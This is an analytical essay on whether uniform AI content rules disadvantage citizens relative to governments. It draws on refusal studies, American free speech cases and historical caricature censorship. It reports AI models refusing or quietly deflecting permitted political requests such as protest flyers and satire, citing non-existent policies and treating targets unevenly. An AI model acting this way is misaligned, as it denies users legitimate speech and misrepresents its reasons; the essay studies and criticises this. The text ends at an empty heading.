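# Whether uniform AI content rules shift expressive power between states and citizens

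## What counts as a uniform AI content rule?

Companies that run generative AI models set rules about what text, images, audio and video the models will produce. Some of these rules cover political content, such as whether a model will draw a real president or write a leaflet for a march. A rule is uniform if its wording treats all users and all targets alike. A uniform rule can still affect people differently, and people disagree about whether such rules disadvantage ordinary citizens more than governments.

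Two events from early 2026 show why the question comes up. In tests for the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers asked Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 for a protest flyer criticising the Chinese government. The model declined on the stated grounds that such a flyer might put people at risk or "escalate tension". (The Oversight Board is the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions.) Two months earlier, the Trump administration had released an edited but realistic picture of the civil rights attorney Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears after her arrest (Fortune, 2026).

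The comparison is imperfect because it sets a text against a picture and Beijing against Washington. Claude Sonnet 4, from the same company, also wrote a flyer against Donald Trump every time the researchers asked for one. The comparison therefore does not show that a rule silenced anyone the White House was mocking. It does show that people and governments can be in very different positions when they face a rule, since a person who wants a flyer has to get it made and then find readers, while the White House already has readers.

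Expressive power here means the ability to produce political content of one's choice and have it reach and affect an audience. An AI company's content rule directly affects only production. Whether it also shifts expressive power depends on what other resources each speaker has and on exactly where the rule applies.

### Where a restriction can sit

A refusal is any failure of a model to produce what the user asked for. Many refusals are open ("I can't help with that"), but others are deflections, which the user may never recognise as refusals. When researchers for the Oversight Board asked for satirical limericks, some models returned verses that did not criticise the target, and the researchers counted these as refusals too.

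Developers can produce either result at several stages, starting with the training data, where a company can remove material before the model learns from it. According to the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, OpenAI does this for its image generator to reduce the personal information and harmful images in the data. This kind of restriction limits the model's skill, because a model does badly at what it has rarely seen.

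After a model's initial training on an enormous amount of data, developers train it further by reinforcing the answers they want. Anthropic has written a long statement of principles for its Claude models, which it calls a constitution. Claude uses the document to generate practice conversations and rank possible answers, and Anthropic can then train later models on the results. This training produces habits stored in the model's weights, the numbers (also called parameters) that training adjusts. A rule against protest flyers, for example, would not appear in the weights as a readable line. The habits also don't always match what the developer intended. OpenAI concedes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with its published rules, and that models may generalise from their training in ways it did not intend.

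It is easier to change system instructions, the text that the AI company or a business building on its model places before the user's message. OpenAI ranks the instructions its models receive, so users and developers can override defaults such as tone but not hard rules.

Separate filters check what goes into the model and what comes out. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026, OpenAI checks the request before image generation starts, then has a second model inspect the text and images going into the generator and, at the end, the finished picture. The company tested these filters on prompts designed to produce forbidden images. For the political prompts, one of the product's two models returned a permitted picture about 90% of the time, the filters blocked about 9%, and 0.35% resulted in the user seeing a forbidden picture. A permitted picture in answer to a forbidden request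 may well be a deflection, and the test did not separate pictures that met some acceptable version of the request from pictures that missed its point.

The last kind of rule is the usage policy, the published terms on what people may do with the model. Companies enforce it by acting on the user rather than the output, and can respond to a breach by warning the user, slowing their access or closing the account. What the filters block can differ from what the policy prohibits. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that running into a block does not by itself mean the user has broken a rule.

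Where a restriction is built in determines how widely it applies. A habit trained into the weights affects every use of the model, including the company's own chatbot, a writing tool that a small firm builds on it, and any copy on a ministry's server, while a filter covers only the service that runs it. The Oversight Board study gives some evidence on which of the two causes political refusals. Its researchers reached the models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, switched off the platforms' additional content filters, and gave every model the same neutral instruction to do exactly what the user asked. Refusals persisted, including in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and in Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The Board says it cannot determine the cause, but with those filters off and the instructions neutral, training seems the most likely source of a good part of the remaining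 refusals.

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. Of eight major models that Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) examined for The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, three were open-weight (from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta) and five were closed (from Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI). Open-weight is a weaker condition than open-source because the developer typically restricts use or withholds some of the code. Running a downloaded model avoids the company's filters and, in practice, its monitoring, but the model keeps its trained behavior. A person with enough skill and hardware can try to train that behavior away, which nobody outside the company can do to the weights of a closed model.

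A downloaded copy of a model also stays the same, while a company can change a hosted service for all its users at once without telling them. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models at regular intervals to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social topics. They found that GPT-4.1's refusals of Israel-related text rose substantially in August 2025, and that GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion in early September. OpenAI had announced neither change. It is unclear whether anyone at the company decided to make these changes, but the effect on users is the same either way.

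### Four kinds of rule that touch politics

Likeness rules govern the use of a real, identifiable person's face or voice. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version that took effect on 20 November, forbid using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". The clause does not mention politicians. It would seem to allow a pen-and-ink caricature of a senator but not a photorealistic image of one taking a bribe, though many cases in between are uncertain. If the picture of Levy Armstrong had come from an OpenAI tool, the rule as written would have covered it, assuming she had not consented, so uniform rules do bind governments on paper.

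Limits on political persuasion govern how a message influences its audience. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, prohibits content designed to manipulate the political views of particular individuals or demographic groups, and no user or developer can override this rule. The *Model Spec* permits persuasion aimed at a broad audience. The model should therefore write a speech for a candidate but decline to write posts that stir up anti-government feeling among British 18-to-25-year-olds by exploiting their money worries.

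Companies differ most on campaign and protest material. Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* ban making any images for political campaigns or to influence an election. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* allow users to get help brainstorming slogans or drafting a speech that a person will deliver. Users may not produce campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, or automate sending them.

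None of this wording mentions protest. A single anti-government flyer that mentions no candidate or ballot measure appears to fall outside OpenAI's definition of campaigning, and the universal standards in Anthropic's policy do not ban protest flyers. Yet models from both companies refused to produce such flyers in the Oversight Board tests, sometimes citing policies that the researchers could not find. The Board warns that a model's explanation of its refusal is poor evidence of the cause. Still, this mismatch between policy and behavior suggests that limits on protest material exist mainly as trained behavior, without a published rule that citizens could read or contest.

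Bans on deception cover impersonation, fake accounts and false information. Anthropic prohibits impersonating real people to mislead an audience but exempts parody, satire and fiction if they are "clearly disclosed". This exemption is less useful to satirists whose jokes depend on briefly fooling the audience than to those who label their work.

These kinds of rules overlap, and one fake video of a minister just before an election could breach three of them. They are also loosely worded. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found that the usage policies of the companies they studied were vague. When a rule is vague, whoever trains the model or tunes the filter in effect decides what is allowed.

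### Uniform for whom?

A "uniform" rule may be the same for every speaker, for every target, or in every country, and a rule can be uniform in one of these senses but not another.

Companies usually promise that their rules apply equally to all speakers. OpenAI states that its limits on campaign messaging apply to "all users, not only official campaigns or registered advocacy organizations", and Anthropic calls its main prohibitions universal. But both companies reserve the right to make exceptions, Anthropic through contracts with some government customers and OpenAI by approving partners case by case. A rule with a government exception is not uniform as written, even if its main prohibition is worded to cover everyone. Anthropic also says that its constitution is for its mainline, general-access models and that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it.

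A rule is uniform across targets if it gives no particular person special protection. Midjourney openly departed from this in 2024, when it blocked images of Joe Biden and Donald Trump ahead of the US election. The block applied to every user, but it gave the two men a protection that other politicians lacked. The company's chief executive, David Holz, said he did not want to spend all his time policing political speech, PBS reported. That reason is believable and probably common, because a blunt rule takes little effort to enforce.

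A uniformly worded rule can also hide uneven treatment. Claude Sonnet 4 declined four of the Oversight Board researchers' five requests for a flyer against Turkey's president. Its stated reason in one answer was a bar on flyers about any political figure "regardless of country", but it wrote all five flyers the researchers requested about King Charles III.

The same written rule can yield different answers in different countries. OpenAI, for example, has its models follow applicable local law in local deployments and tell the user when they have left something out for that reason. A model can also apply one country's law to requests from another. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, refused a request from Australia for a flyer against the King of Thailand, citing Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to the monarch. The same model did not give King Charles this protection.

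The argument that uniform rules favour states concerns rules that apply equally to all speakers and targets. A rule that varies with local law can still qualify within each country. If a model protects Xi Jinping more than it protects Donald Trump, citizens may well be losing out, but the harm comes from uneven treatment, which the company could in principle fix by applying its own rule evenly. Such cases therefore don't support the argument, which is interesting only if some disadvantage to citizens would remain after that fix.

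### States, citizens and everyone in between

The state here means government bodies and people who hold public office, when they speak in that role. It is sometimes hard to tell whether an officeholder is doing so. In September 2025, Trump posted a fabricated video of Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, in a sombrero on Truth Social, the social network Trump owns a large part of. PolitiFact counted 19,400 reshares. The following month, he posted another AI video, which showed him dumping sludge on protesters, and the White House communications director cheered it on, according to Axios' *Trump's AI memes testing limits between satire and misinformation* (2025). An account that draws on the standing and staff of an office is better treated as official than as private.

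Citizens here are people who hold no public office, acting alone or in loose groups, regardless of nationality. The contrast with the state is clearest between an official account and one person with a phone, but many political speakers are neither. According to The Daily Signal, the campaign arm of the Senate Republicans has made a video in which an AI likeness of James Talarico, a Democratic candidate in Texas, reads his old posts aloud. A party committee is not part of the state, even when its party governs, but it has money, lawyers and a mailing list. Large companies are in a similar position and can also negotiate their contracts. Professional satirists are legally citizens, but those who can draw and have a newspaper to print their work lose little when a model refuses a request.

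Middle cases such as party committees and national newspapers help test whether uniform rules favour states in particular. If a uniform rule leaves these speakers about as well placed as a ministry, it favours speakers with resources, and states benefit more only because they usually have more resources. The rule favours states as such only if governments have some advantage that a rich private speaker cannot buy.

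## How can the same rule weaken one speaker more than another?

What a speaker loses to a refusal depends on what the speaker can do next. A ministry's press officer whose image generator refuses a request can ask a designer down the corridor to make the picture. A student organising a march may have nobody to ask, and then the same refusal from the same model ends the matter. The claim that uniform rules favour states generalises from pairs like this one, and it needs four premises:

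1. AI content rules block political speech that citizens want to make. This would be false if models nearly always fulfilled such requests, or refused only things that citizens seldom ask for.
2. States can replace most of what the rules block. Evidence against this would be governments that rely on the same commercial tools as everyone else and drop an idea when the tool refuses.
3. Citizens replace less of it than states do. A study could refute this by following people after a refusal and finding that nearly all of them got what they wanted by rewording the request, trying another model or doing the work by hand.
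4. The lost speech would have mattered politically. Research would count against this if it showed that extra political content changes little in what audiences believe or do.

Some evidence that looks relevant doesn't bear on any of these. For example, a defence ministry's special contract for analysing intelligence reports doesn't help it replace a poster that an AI refused to make. Evidence that refusals annoy citizens doesn't support the argument either, because the claim is about how citizens fare compared with states.

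The premises also don't specify how many of the state's own requests the rules block. A government that can replace most blocked content might still lose more than its citizens do if a rule targets the kind of content governments like to make. Simple arithmetic shows when that happens.

### A simple model of what each speaker keeps

Suppose someone asks a model for 100 pieces of political content and the model refuses 34 of them. If the person gets 10 of the 34 made in some other way, 24 never appear and 76 do. More generally, let r be the refusal rate, the share of requests that the model refuses, and let q be the replacement rate, the share of refused requests that the speaker fulfils by other means. The speaker then loses r(1 − q) and keeps

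K = 1 − r(1 − q).

Power over production shifts towards the state when r(1 − q) is larger for citizens than for the state. The citizens' K divided by the state's K measures the size of the shift. Without any rule, both values are 1, so the ratio is also 1. A ratio below 1 means that citizens have lost power relative to the state.

| Illustrative case | Speaker | r | q | Share lost | Share kept (K) |
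|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses both equally often | Citizens | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.238 | 0.762 |
| | State | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.017 | 0.983 |
| The rule mostly blocks what states want | Citizens | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.070 | 0.930 |
| | State | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.100 | 0.900 |

The 0.34 comes from tests of how often models refuse to criticise or mock governments. All the other numbers are invented to show how the formula behaves.

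With equal refusal rates the ratio is 0.775, so citizens' output has fallen by 22.5% relative to the state's. Most of that comes from the gap in replacement. If citizens replaced 90% of refused requests, the ratio would be about 0.98 at the same refusal rate. Researchers therefore can't settle the argument by counting refusals. A large company with its own design department might also replace 95%, and would then keep as large a share of its output as the state does.

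A uniform rule can produce unequal refusal rates because speakers ask for different things. Under a ban on realistic fakes of private people, for example, a government might want such pictures to discredit its critics, while most citizens have little use for them. In the table's version of this case, the ratio is 1.033, so power shifts slightly towards citizens even though the state is far better at getting round the ban.

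The state loses more than citizens when its refusal rate exceeds theirs by a factor of more than (1 − q for citizens) / (1 − q for the state), where q is the replacement rate. With the replacement rates for the fakes, that factor is 3.5, which the state passes once the model refuses over 35% of its requests. With the replacement rates in the other case, the factor is 14. If citizens face a refusal rate of 34% in that case, no rule could make the state lose more than they do, because the model would have to refuse more than 100% of the state's requests. A state that can replace nearly everything the model refuses loses little, whichever requests the rule blocks.

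The formula's biggest omission is audience size. K counts pieces of content, not the people who see them. If every piece by a given speaker reached the same number of people, the 22.5% relative fall would hold whether a ministry had a thousand followers or ten million, but it would matter much less to a speaker with hardly any readers. Real audiences also vary widely from piece to piece, and a model might refuse the one picture that would have spread.

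K also counts a late or crude replacement as a full one, so a flyer for Saturday's march counts as replaced even if it is ready the following Monday. It leaves out people who never ask because they expect a refusal, and it does not distinguish a professional cartoonist, who can replace almost anything, from a teenager who can replace almost nothing. K also ignores how other people's content affects a speaker. A convincing fake can damage a critic's credibility, so a rule that stops the fake protects her expressive power without changing her K.

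K compares a restricted model with an unrestricted one, so a citizen who keeps 76% of what an unrestricted model would provide may still be making far more political content than anyone could in 2020. On these numbers, the rule makes citizens weaker than they might have been, but that doesn't mean AI has left them worse off.

### Why a small obstacle stops some speakers and not others

Replacement rates differ partly because replacement takes effort and resources. In *Censored* (2018), a book on internet censorship in China, the political scientist Margaret Roberts uses the word "friction" for a restriction that makes speaking or getting information harder but not impossible, and she compares it to a tax. China's firewall blocks many foreign websites, but people can get past it with a virtual private network (VPN), software that routes their traffic through another country. This takes some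 money, time and know-how. Most people don't do it, often because the blocked page isn't worth the bother rather than because they are afraid. Those who do tend to be better educated, better off and more interested in politics.

An AI refusal is friction in this sense because the user can get around it by rephrasing the request, trying a competitor, downloading an open-weight model or working by hand. When the same refusal adds an hour of work, a ministry can give that work to paid staff, while a volunteer has to do it in the evening.

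The analogy with China has limits. The Chinese government imposes friction to keep people away from certain information, and it can punish people where friction fails. An AI company has competitors that would gladly serve the users it turns away, and if their rules differ enough, getting around a refusal may take only a minute. Friction can also backfire. William Hobbs and Roberts found that when the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram during the 2014 Hong Kong protests, many users got VPNs, which also gave them access to other blocked sites.

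That episode suggests people are more willing to make the effort to find a replacement when they notice that something is missing. If so, deflections may do more damage than open refusals. Someone who asks for a satirical limerick and gets a harmless one may decide that the model isn't very funny and not try another. For requests like that, the replacement rate could be close to zero, even with a dozen other models easily available.

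### Neutral rules in the American courts

American judges have faced the same problem in cases about doorbells, lampposts and front lawns. Struthers, Ohio, once made it an offence to ring a doorbell to hand out leaflets, whatever their content, because many residents worked nights in the steel industry and slept during the day. A local court fined a Jehovah's Witness $10 for calling at a house with an invitation to a religious meeting.

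In *Martin v. City of Struthers* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a city's ban on door-to-door leafleting. Justice Hugo Black wrote that such leafleting is "essential to the poorly financed causes of little people". According to a footnote, the ban would presumably also have stopped citizens from delivering pamphlets for the Treasury's war bond campaign. The ban thus hindered the federal government too, but the Treasury could also sell bonds by radio and poster, which a lone leafleter could not afford. Black gave less weight to this concern for poorly financed causes, however, than to the argument that householders could decide for themselves whom to turn away, so the city did not need a general ban.

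Courts sometimes upheld a rule even though it restricted a cheap medium that poorer speakers depended on. Los Angeles prohibited anyone from posting signs on public property, and in one week of March 1979 its workers removed 1,207 of them. Forty-eight supported Roland Vincent, a candidate for the city council, and most of the others seem to have been commercial. Vincent's supporters sued, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ban six to three in *City Council of Los Angeles v. Taxpayers for Vincent* (1984), finding no hint of bias in its wording or enforcement.

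The majority assumed that the campaigners would spend their money on other forms of communication but would still say less in total because of the ban. In the formula, q was between zero and one. The justices accepted this loss because the trial court had found that there were plenty of other ways to campaign. They acknowledged the Court's "special solicitude" for cheap forms of expression but said that it had "practical boundaries".

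Justice William Brennan, in dissent, thought the number of signs in the city was evidence that many speakers had nothing else nearly as good. He added that signs on private property need a willing owner, and that a group campaigning for a higher property tax would have trouble finding one. Vincent's supporters had similarly argued that the ban gave property owners an advantage in election campaigns over people who didn't own property. Their argument is the closest in these cases to the one about AI rules, but the Court left it undecided because the lower court had apparently not considered it. According to Karst (1986), critics of the ruling in *City Council of Los Angeles v. Taxpayers for Vincent* saw it as part of an "inegalitarian trend" in the Court's free speech decisions.

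Ten years after writing the Vincent opinion, Justice John Paul Stevens reached the opposite result in the U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Ladue v. Gilleo* (1994). Ladue, a suburb of St. Louis, banned almost all signs at private homes to avoid clutter, with ten exemptions, including one for the city's own signs. Margaret Gilleo had put a sheet of paper reading "For Peace in the Gulf" in an upstairs window. The justices assumed for the sake of argument that the exemptions were fair, but unanimously struck down the ban because it stopped too much speech.

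The city had argued that Gilleo could still write letters, make telephone calls, buy newspaper advertisements or put a sticker on her car. Stevens replied that for people of modest means or limited mobility a yard sign "may have no practical substitute". He thought the extra time or money an alternative required might keep even richer people from taking part in a debate. He added that a substitute would not always carry the same message, because passers-by who see a peace sign on a retired general's lawn can tell who is speaking.

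Stevens added in a footnote that losing an inexpensive medium deters individuals more than businesses or political organisations, because individuals rarely gain anything tangible from speaking. This matters for AI rules because it applies regardless of wealth. A wealthy citizen might still give up after a refusal, while a ministry's press office, like a business advertising a product, carries on because the campaign is its job.

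The Vincent and Ladue decisions differed largely because the judges viewed the alternatives differently, and nobody in either case measured how much speech people replaced. The findings in Vincent listed what the campaigners "remain free" to do, such as parading and handing out leaflets, but did not establish how many would do so. It would be the same mistake to conclude that citizens' replacement rate must be high because open-weight models and pencils are available.

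### Equal wording and equal effect

Lawyers call a restriction content-neutral if it applies whatever the message is. In *Content-Neutral Restrictions* (1987), the best-known analysis of the subject, Geoffrey Stone observed that neutral limits on a means of communication "can significantly impair the ability of individuals to communicate their views". Stevens quoted this passage in the Ladue case.

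However, courts seldom act on unequal effects. In 1975 the legal scholar Kenneth Karst predicted that courts would come to presume a neutral rule invalid if it burdened some kinds of message more than others. Stone reported in *Kenneth Karst's Equality as a Central Principle in the First Amendment* (2008) that such rulings had been "few and very far between". In one, the Supreme Court exempted the Socialist Workers Party from a law on disclosing campaign contributions because officials and private citizens had long harassed the party and disclosure would probably have devastated it.

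Judges are much stricter about unequal wording. Stone's example is a law that let actors wear a US military uniform only if the performance didn't tend to discredit the armed forces. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction of a man who had worn one in a skit against the Vietnam War. Stone points out that the government could have cured the inequality by banning the uniform on stage for everybody, but that wouldn't have helped a speaker who needed the uniform. Likewise, repealing the ten exemptions in Ladue would have made the ban equal, but Gilleo still would have been left without her sign.

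The doctrine's purpose may partly explain this emphasis. *Private Speech, Public Purpose*, an article in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, argues that the distinction between content-neutral and content-based rules serves to detect bad motives in government. A rule that silences poorer speakers by accident will naturally pass a test designed to catch officials who want to silence their opponents. If uniform AI rules weaken citizens, they probably also do so mostly by accident, so evidence that a company meant no harm wouldn't count against any of the four premises.

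Many AI rules are uniform but not neutral in the legal sense. *First Amendment 101* (2026), a guide from the American Civil Liberties Union, describes a content-based law as one that restricts speech because of its substance. *Content-Neutral Restrictions Revisited* notes that the Supreme Court has had trouble distinguishing content-based laws from content-neutral ones, but a law against protest flyers would be an easy case. American courts would almost certainly strike it down because it singles out one kind of message, even though it binds every speaker equally. Ladue's ban, by contrast, fell as heavily on birthday banners as on peace signs. A model that writes birthday cards but refuses to write protest flyers specifically disadvantages people who want to protest.

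### Why these cases bind governments and not AI companies

The First Amendment limits Congress, and the Fourteenth Amendment extends that limit to states and cities, but OpenAI and Anthropic are private companies. A user therefore has no claim against Anthropic like the one Gilleo had against Ladue if Claude refuses to help with a flyer, however few alternatives the user has. If officials forced a company to adopt a rule, the user might have a claim against the officials. Otherwise, the cases can help us reason about unequal effects but have no legal force over a usage policy.

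The same constitutional clause leaves governments free to speak for themselves. Pleasant Grove, a city in Utah, put a Ten Commandments monument donated by a private club in a public park. It later rejected a monument bearing the Seven Aphorisms of Summum, a small religious organisation. In *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court treated permanent monuments in a public park as the government's own speech, which the Free Speech Clause does not regulate. Governments still face other limits. They may not establish a religion, statutes can restrict what officials advocate, and voters can remove those officials.

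Together with the Vincent decision, this means an American city can clear everyone else's posters from its lampposts and hang its own banners there. In that respect, a uniform AI rule restricts governments more than American free speech law does. Unless the company grants an exception, the rule applies to the mayor's press office as well as to protesters, and the mayor keeps an advantage only by being better able to replace what the model refuses to produce.

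## What happened when earlier governments made general rules about caricature?

For much of the nineteenth century, French governments required official approval for every printed picture. They dropped the requirement after revolutions and brought it back when they felt threatened. The judges in the American sign cases had to guess how people would cope with losing a cheap medium, but the French record gives some evidence of what satirists actually did. Britain and the United States relied on taxes, prosecutions and libel law instead, with different results.

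### France: approval for pictures but not for text

Louis-Philippe became king in the July Revolution of 1830, under a charter that promised never to restore censorship. Artists could publish without permission, but within months a new law let courts imprison people for attacking the king's authority. The government soon prosecuted Charles Philipon, who published the satirical weekly *La Caricature*, over a drawing in which a mason who looked like the king plastered over references to the revolution.

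*Of Pears and Kings* (Mainardi, 2020) describes the trial on 14 November 1831, at which Philipon argued that a resemblance proved nothing. He drew four sketches in which the king's face gradually turned into a pear. If the first was criminal, he said, then so was the second, because it looked like the first, and so on to the pear. The court sentenced him to six months in prison and fined him 2,000 francs.

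The case made the pear famous, and people chalked pears on walls all over Paris. Philipon later sold the four sketches as a poster, at two sous a sheet, to pay another fine. When a court ordered his daily paper, *Le Charivari*, to print a judgment against it, he had the text set in the shape of a pear. Juries acquitted Philipon so often that prosecutors eventually pursued only the most flagrant drawings.

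Honoré Daumier, one of Philipon's artists, went to prison for six months over "Gargantua", an 1831 lithograph of the king as a giant swallowing the nation's money. According to the Dutch book-history journal *De Boekenwereld*, prosecutors also charged the publisher and the lithographer.

In July 1835 the king narrowly survived an assassination attempt, and parliament responded with the law of 9 September. The law banned anyone from publishing, exhibiting or selling drawings, engravings, lithographs, medals, prints or emblems "of any kind" without prior approval from the interior minister or a prefect. Text needed no such approval, so a satirist was still free to write what he needed permission to publish as a drawing. To reconcile the law with the charter, the justice minister, Jean-Charles Persil, claimed that the charter protected only opinions. He argued that exhibiting a drawing turns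 an opinion into "a deed, an action, a behavior" (quoted in Robert Justin Goldstein, *Nineteenth-Century French Political Censorship*, 2008).

Other officials were more open about whom they feared. In 1852 the police minister told his subordinates that reading even the worst page of a bad book takes time and some intelligence, while everyone understands a picture at once. In a debate in 1880, the deputy Emile Villiers called drawings a "means of speaking even to the illiterate".

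The rule required everyone to get approval for every image, whoever it showed, but officials decided according to the drawing's politics. Another deputy, Robert Mitchell, said in 1880 that officials always forbade drawings that displeased the government, while the ones they liked hung in every bookshop window. The rule therefore restricted opposition artists and, indirectly, the part of the public that could not read, but not the government's own message. Officials also found it awkward to run. *Le Charivari*'s readers could spot a provocative print immediately, but the police had to look it up in a published list of approved images. *Managing the Image of France* quotes a report calling that list an inextricable jumble.

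Philipon closed *La Caricature* on 27 August 1835, about two weeks before the law took effect, and filled the last page with the law's provisions, typeset in the shape of three pears. *Le Charivari* continued to publish. *Censorship commented by Philipon* (2007) describes how its 4 November issue appeared without a lithograph because the ban on the planned print reached the printer too late to find a substitute. The University of Warwick notes that several more issues that year consisted only of text, some with a blank page. After that, the paper's artists drew social manners instead of politics. Daumier's best-known character of the next few years was Robert Macaire, a swindler who sold worthless shares, and readers could interpret him as they liked.

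Under the law, political caricature more or less vanished from print until the revolution of 1848, which also removed the king, so the law evidently didn't protect him. Goldstein finds the same pattern elsewhere. Publishers founded 35 illustrated satirical journals in Berlin alone in 1848, and after the revolution failed, most German ones turned from politics to jokes about drunks and mothers-in-law. In Russia, perhaps 500 caricature journals appeared when censorship collapsed in 1905, compared with fewer than 100 in the previous ninety years. These numbers overstate what the rules alone suppressed, because a revolution also gives people more to draw about, but the rules very likely still suppressed a good deal.

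Punishing a caricature after publication often drew more attention to it. In 1898 a German court jailed staff of the magazine *Simplicissimus* for mocking the emperor, and one of the staff recalled that its circulation rose from 15,000 to about 85,000 within weeks. In 1901 the French government banned street sales of a magazine issue that showed the British king's face on a woman's bare buttocks. The issue was reprinted ten times and sold 250,000 copies. Prior approval avoids this kind of publicity because the public never sees the picture. *Le Charivari* partly got round this by printing blank pages, which showed readers that something was missing. When an AI model refuses a request, only the person who asked sees the refusal.

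In the 1870s the French state also tried something close to a modern likeness rule. It banned caricatures of some foreign leaders and allowed others only with the subject's permission. The journal *Le Grelot* complained that it could say whatever it wanted, subject to inspection by half a dozen censors and 50 or 75 foreign ambassadors.

McKee's *The Record of Prints and Photographs which were Refused Authorization for Publication* traces the approval requirement from 1820 through its renewals in 1822, 1835 and 1852 to its final abolition by the press law of 29 July 1881. Article 14 of that law, reproduced in *Loi du 29 juillet 1881 sur la Liberté de la Presse*, still allowed ministers to ban a foreign newspaper from circulating in France.

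### Deposits: the same price for everyone

French governments controlled text by other means. From 1819, the founder of a newspaper had to pay the state a deposit, the *cautionnement*. Anne-Sophie Lambert, in a history of press freedom for the French national library, explains that the deposit guaranteed the paper could pay its fines, and that the system limited the creation of new papers.

The September laws of 1835 raised the deposit that a founder had to place with the Treasury before selling a copy from 48,000 francs to 100,000. The new sum equalled a year's income from 1,250 subscribers at 80 francs each, a common price at the time. A rich founder could deposit the money and start publishing, but a poor one needed a rich backer, who might well want a say in the contents.

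The deposit rule in the law of 16 July 1850 was neutrally worded. In the text reproduced in 1851.fr's *Loi 16 juillet 1850 presse* (2020), the deposit varied by place and frequency of publication, regardless of a paper's opinions. Another provision did more harm to papers that prosecutors disliked, because a prosecutor could use it to drain a small paper's funds without winning a case. If the manager of a provincial paper was awaiting trial for a press offence and was indicted again, he had three days to hand over half the maximum fine for the new charge, whether or not he appealed.

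When the government revived the deposit required of newspapers in the summer of 1848, after a few months of real press freedom, the priest and radical journalist Félicité de Lamennais shut his paper. He wrote in the last issue that people now needed a great deal of gold to have the right to speak, and ended with "Silence to the poor!"

Reading a newspaper was easier than founding one. Early in the century, according to the BnF, the national library, four people would often split an 80-franc subscription, and others paid a sou to read a paper for a few hours. Lambert reports that the circulation of the Paris dailies quadrupled between 1830 and 1848, despite the deposits. The deposit didn't keep people from reading newspapers, but it probably did rather well at keeping ownership among the well-off, if that was the aim. It lasted on and off until 1881.

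Some governments set rules according to how wealthy a work's readers were likely to be. Berkowitz, a lawyer and historian of censorship, notes that France, Germany and Russia at various times censored cheap works before publication but exempted expensive ones. The tsar let *The Kreutzer Sonata* appear in Tolstoy's collected works because, he said, not everyone could afford the set.

### Britain: a tax, a jury and a pension

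Britain had no censorship of caricature after 1695, but it did tax newspapers. The stamp duty reached fourpence a copy in 1815, and Hagley's *Tax on Knowledge* says the government meant to make papers too expensive for working people. Papers that carried comment but no news were exempt, so in 1816 the radical journalist William Cobbett began selling a twopenny version of his *Political Register* without news.

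In 1819 Parliament closed the gap by extending the duty to cheap periodicals that commented on public affairs. The new act's definition, still recorded in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* of 1860, covered small papers priced under sixpence. Publishers also had to give a bond of several hundred pounds against future libel fines, much like the French deposit. The act named nobody, but according to The Peel Web, a site on British political history, it was aimed mainly at Cobbett. He responded with a stamped edition for the provinces and an unstamped one for London, but neither could sell for less than sixpence, three times the old price of twopence. His readership and influence fell at once.

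According to the same history, only a publisher of independent wealth could consider starting a legal newspaper while the fourpenny duty lasted. This is the clearest case in the record of a uniform rule that weakened poorer speakers more than richer ones. The duty also cost the state almost nothing, because when a ministry paid for a friendly paper's stamps, the money returned to the government.

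The other response was to break the law by publishing without a stamp. Radicals published large numbers of unstamped papers between 1830 and 1836, and hundreds of sellers went to prison. Enforcement was very uneven. According to the Peel Web, the *Penny Magazine* was also unstamped and illegal, but nobody arrested its patron Henry Brougham, who was Lord Chancellor when it began. Joshua Hobson, who edited an unstamped paper in Yorkshire, explained the difference: "They are rich; I am poor". The duty had achieved its aim against Cobbett in the short run, but it later produced an illegal press that was angrier than he was. Parliament cut the duty to a penny in 1836 and abolished it in 1855.

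Satirical pamphlets fell under a different general rule, the law of blasphemous and seditious libel. Early in 1817 the London bookseller William Hone published three political parodies, written as a catechism, a litany and a creed. NCAC's *A parody on the late John Wilkes's Catechism of a Ministeral Member* reports that the Attorney General relied on a charge of blasphemy because he feared a jury would acquit Hone of sedition. Past Tense's *Today in London's legal history* (2016) adds that the government wanted a show trial to intimidate other radicals.

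The government tried Hone three times, on 18, 19 and 20 December 1817, and lost each time. Hone could not afford to leave his defence to lawyers, so he spoke for himself, for more than six hours each day. He argued that the law was being applied unevenly and that his real offence was political. As evidence, he read out parodies of scripture by respectable men whom nobody had prosecuted, including George Canning, by then a cabinet minister. The juries seem to have noticed that the Attorney General was treating Hone and Canning differently even though the law's wording made no distinction between them.

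The prosecutions still had some effect. In a letter that *The Times* printed on 24 December, Hone promised never to parody scripture or the church service again and urged others not to. He technically kept his promise by switching to nursery rhymes. *The Political House that Jack Built*, which he published in 1819 with woodcuts by George Cruikshank, went through dozens of editions. The radical publisher Richard Carlile also turned a trial into a book. Tried for blasphemy in 1819 for selling Thomas Paine's *The Age of Reason*, he read the whole work aloud in his defence. He was convicted, but his wife then sold 10,000 copies of it as a trial report. The method was risky, though, and Carlile spent about nine years of his life in prison.

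The British state could also buy satire. James Gillray, the leading caricaturist of the 1790s, had mocked the king and the prime minister, William Pitt, as readily as their opponents. From 1797 Pitt's government secretly paid him £200 a year under an arrangement Canning helped make, and for the next few years Gillray aimed mainly at the opposition and the French. The government needed no rule for this. It also didn't need Gillray to reach the poor. His prints sold for what *The History of the Nineteenth Century in Caricature* calls "the prohibitive price of several shillings", so although passers-by could look at them in the print-shop window, the buyers were people with votes and influence. A government that can hire the best artist in the country has a replacement rate close to one, and it can also deprive its critics of that artist.

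### The United States: no rule, a rule about animals, and an exception for public figures

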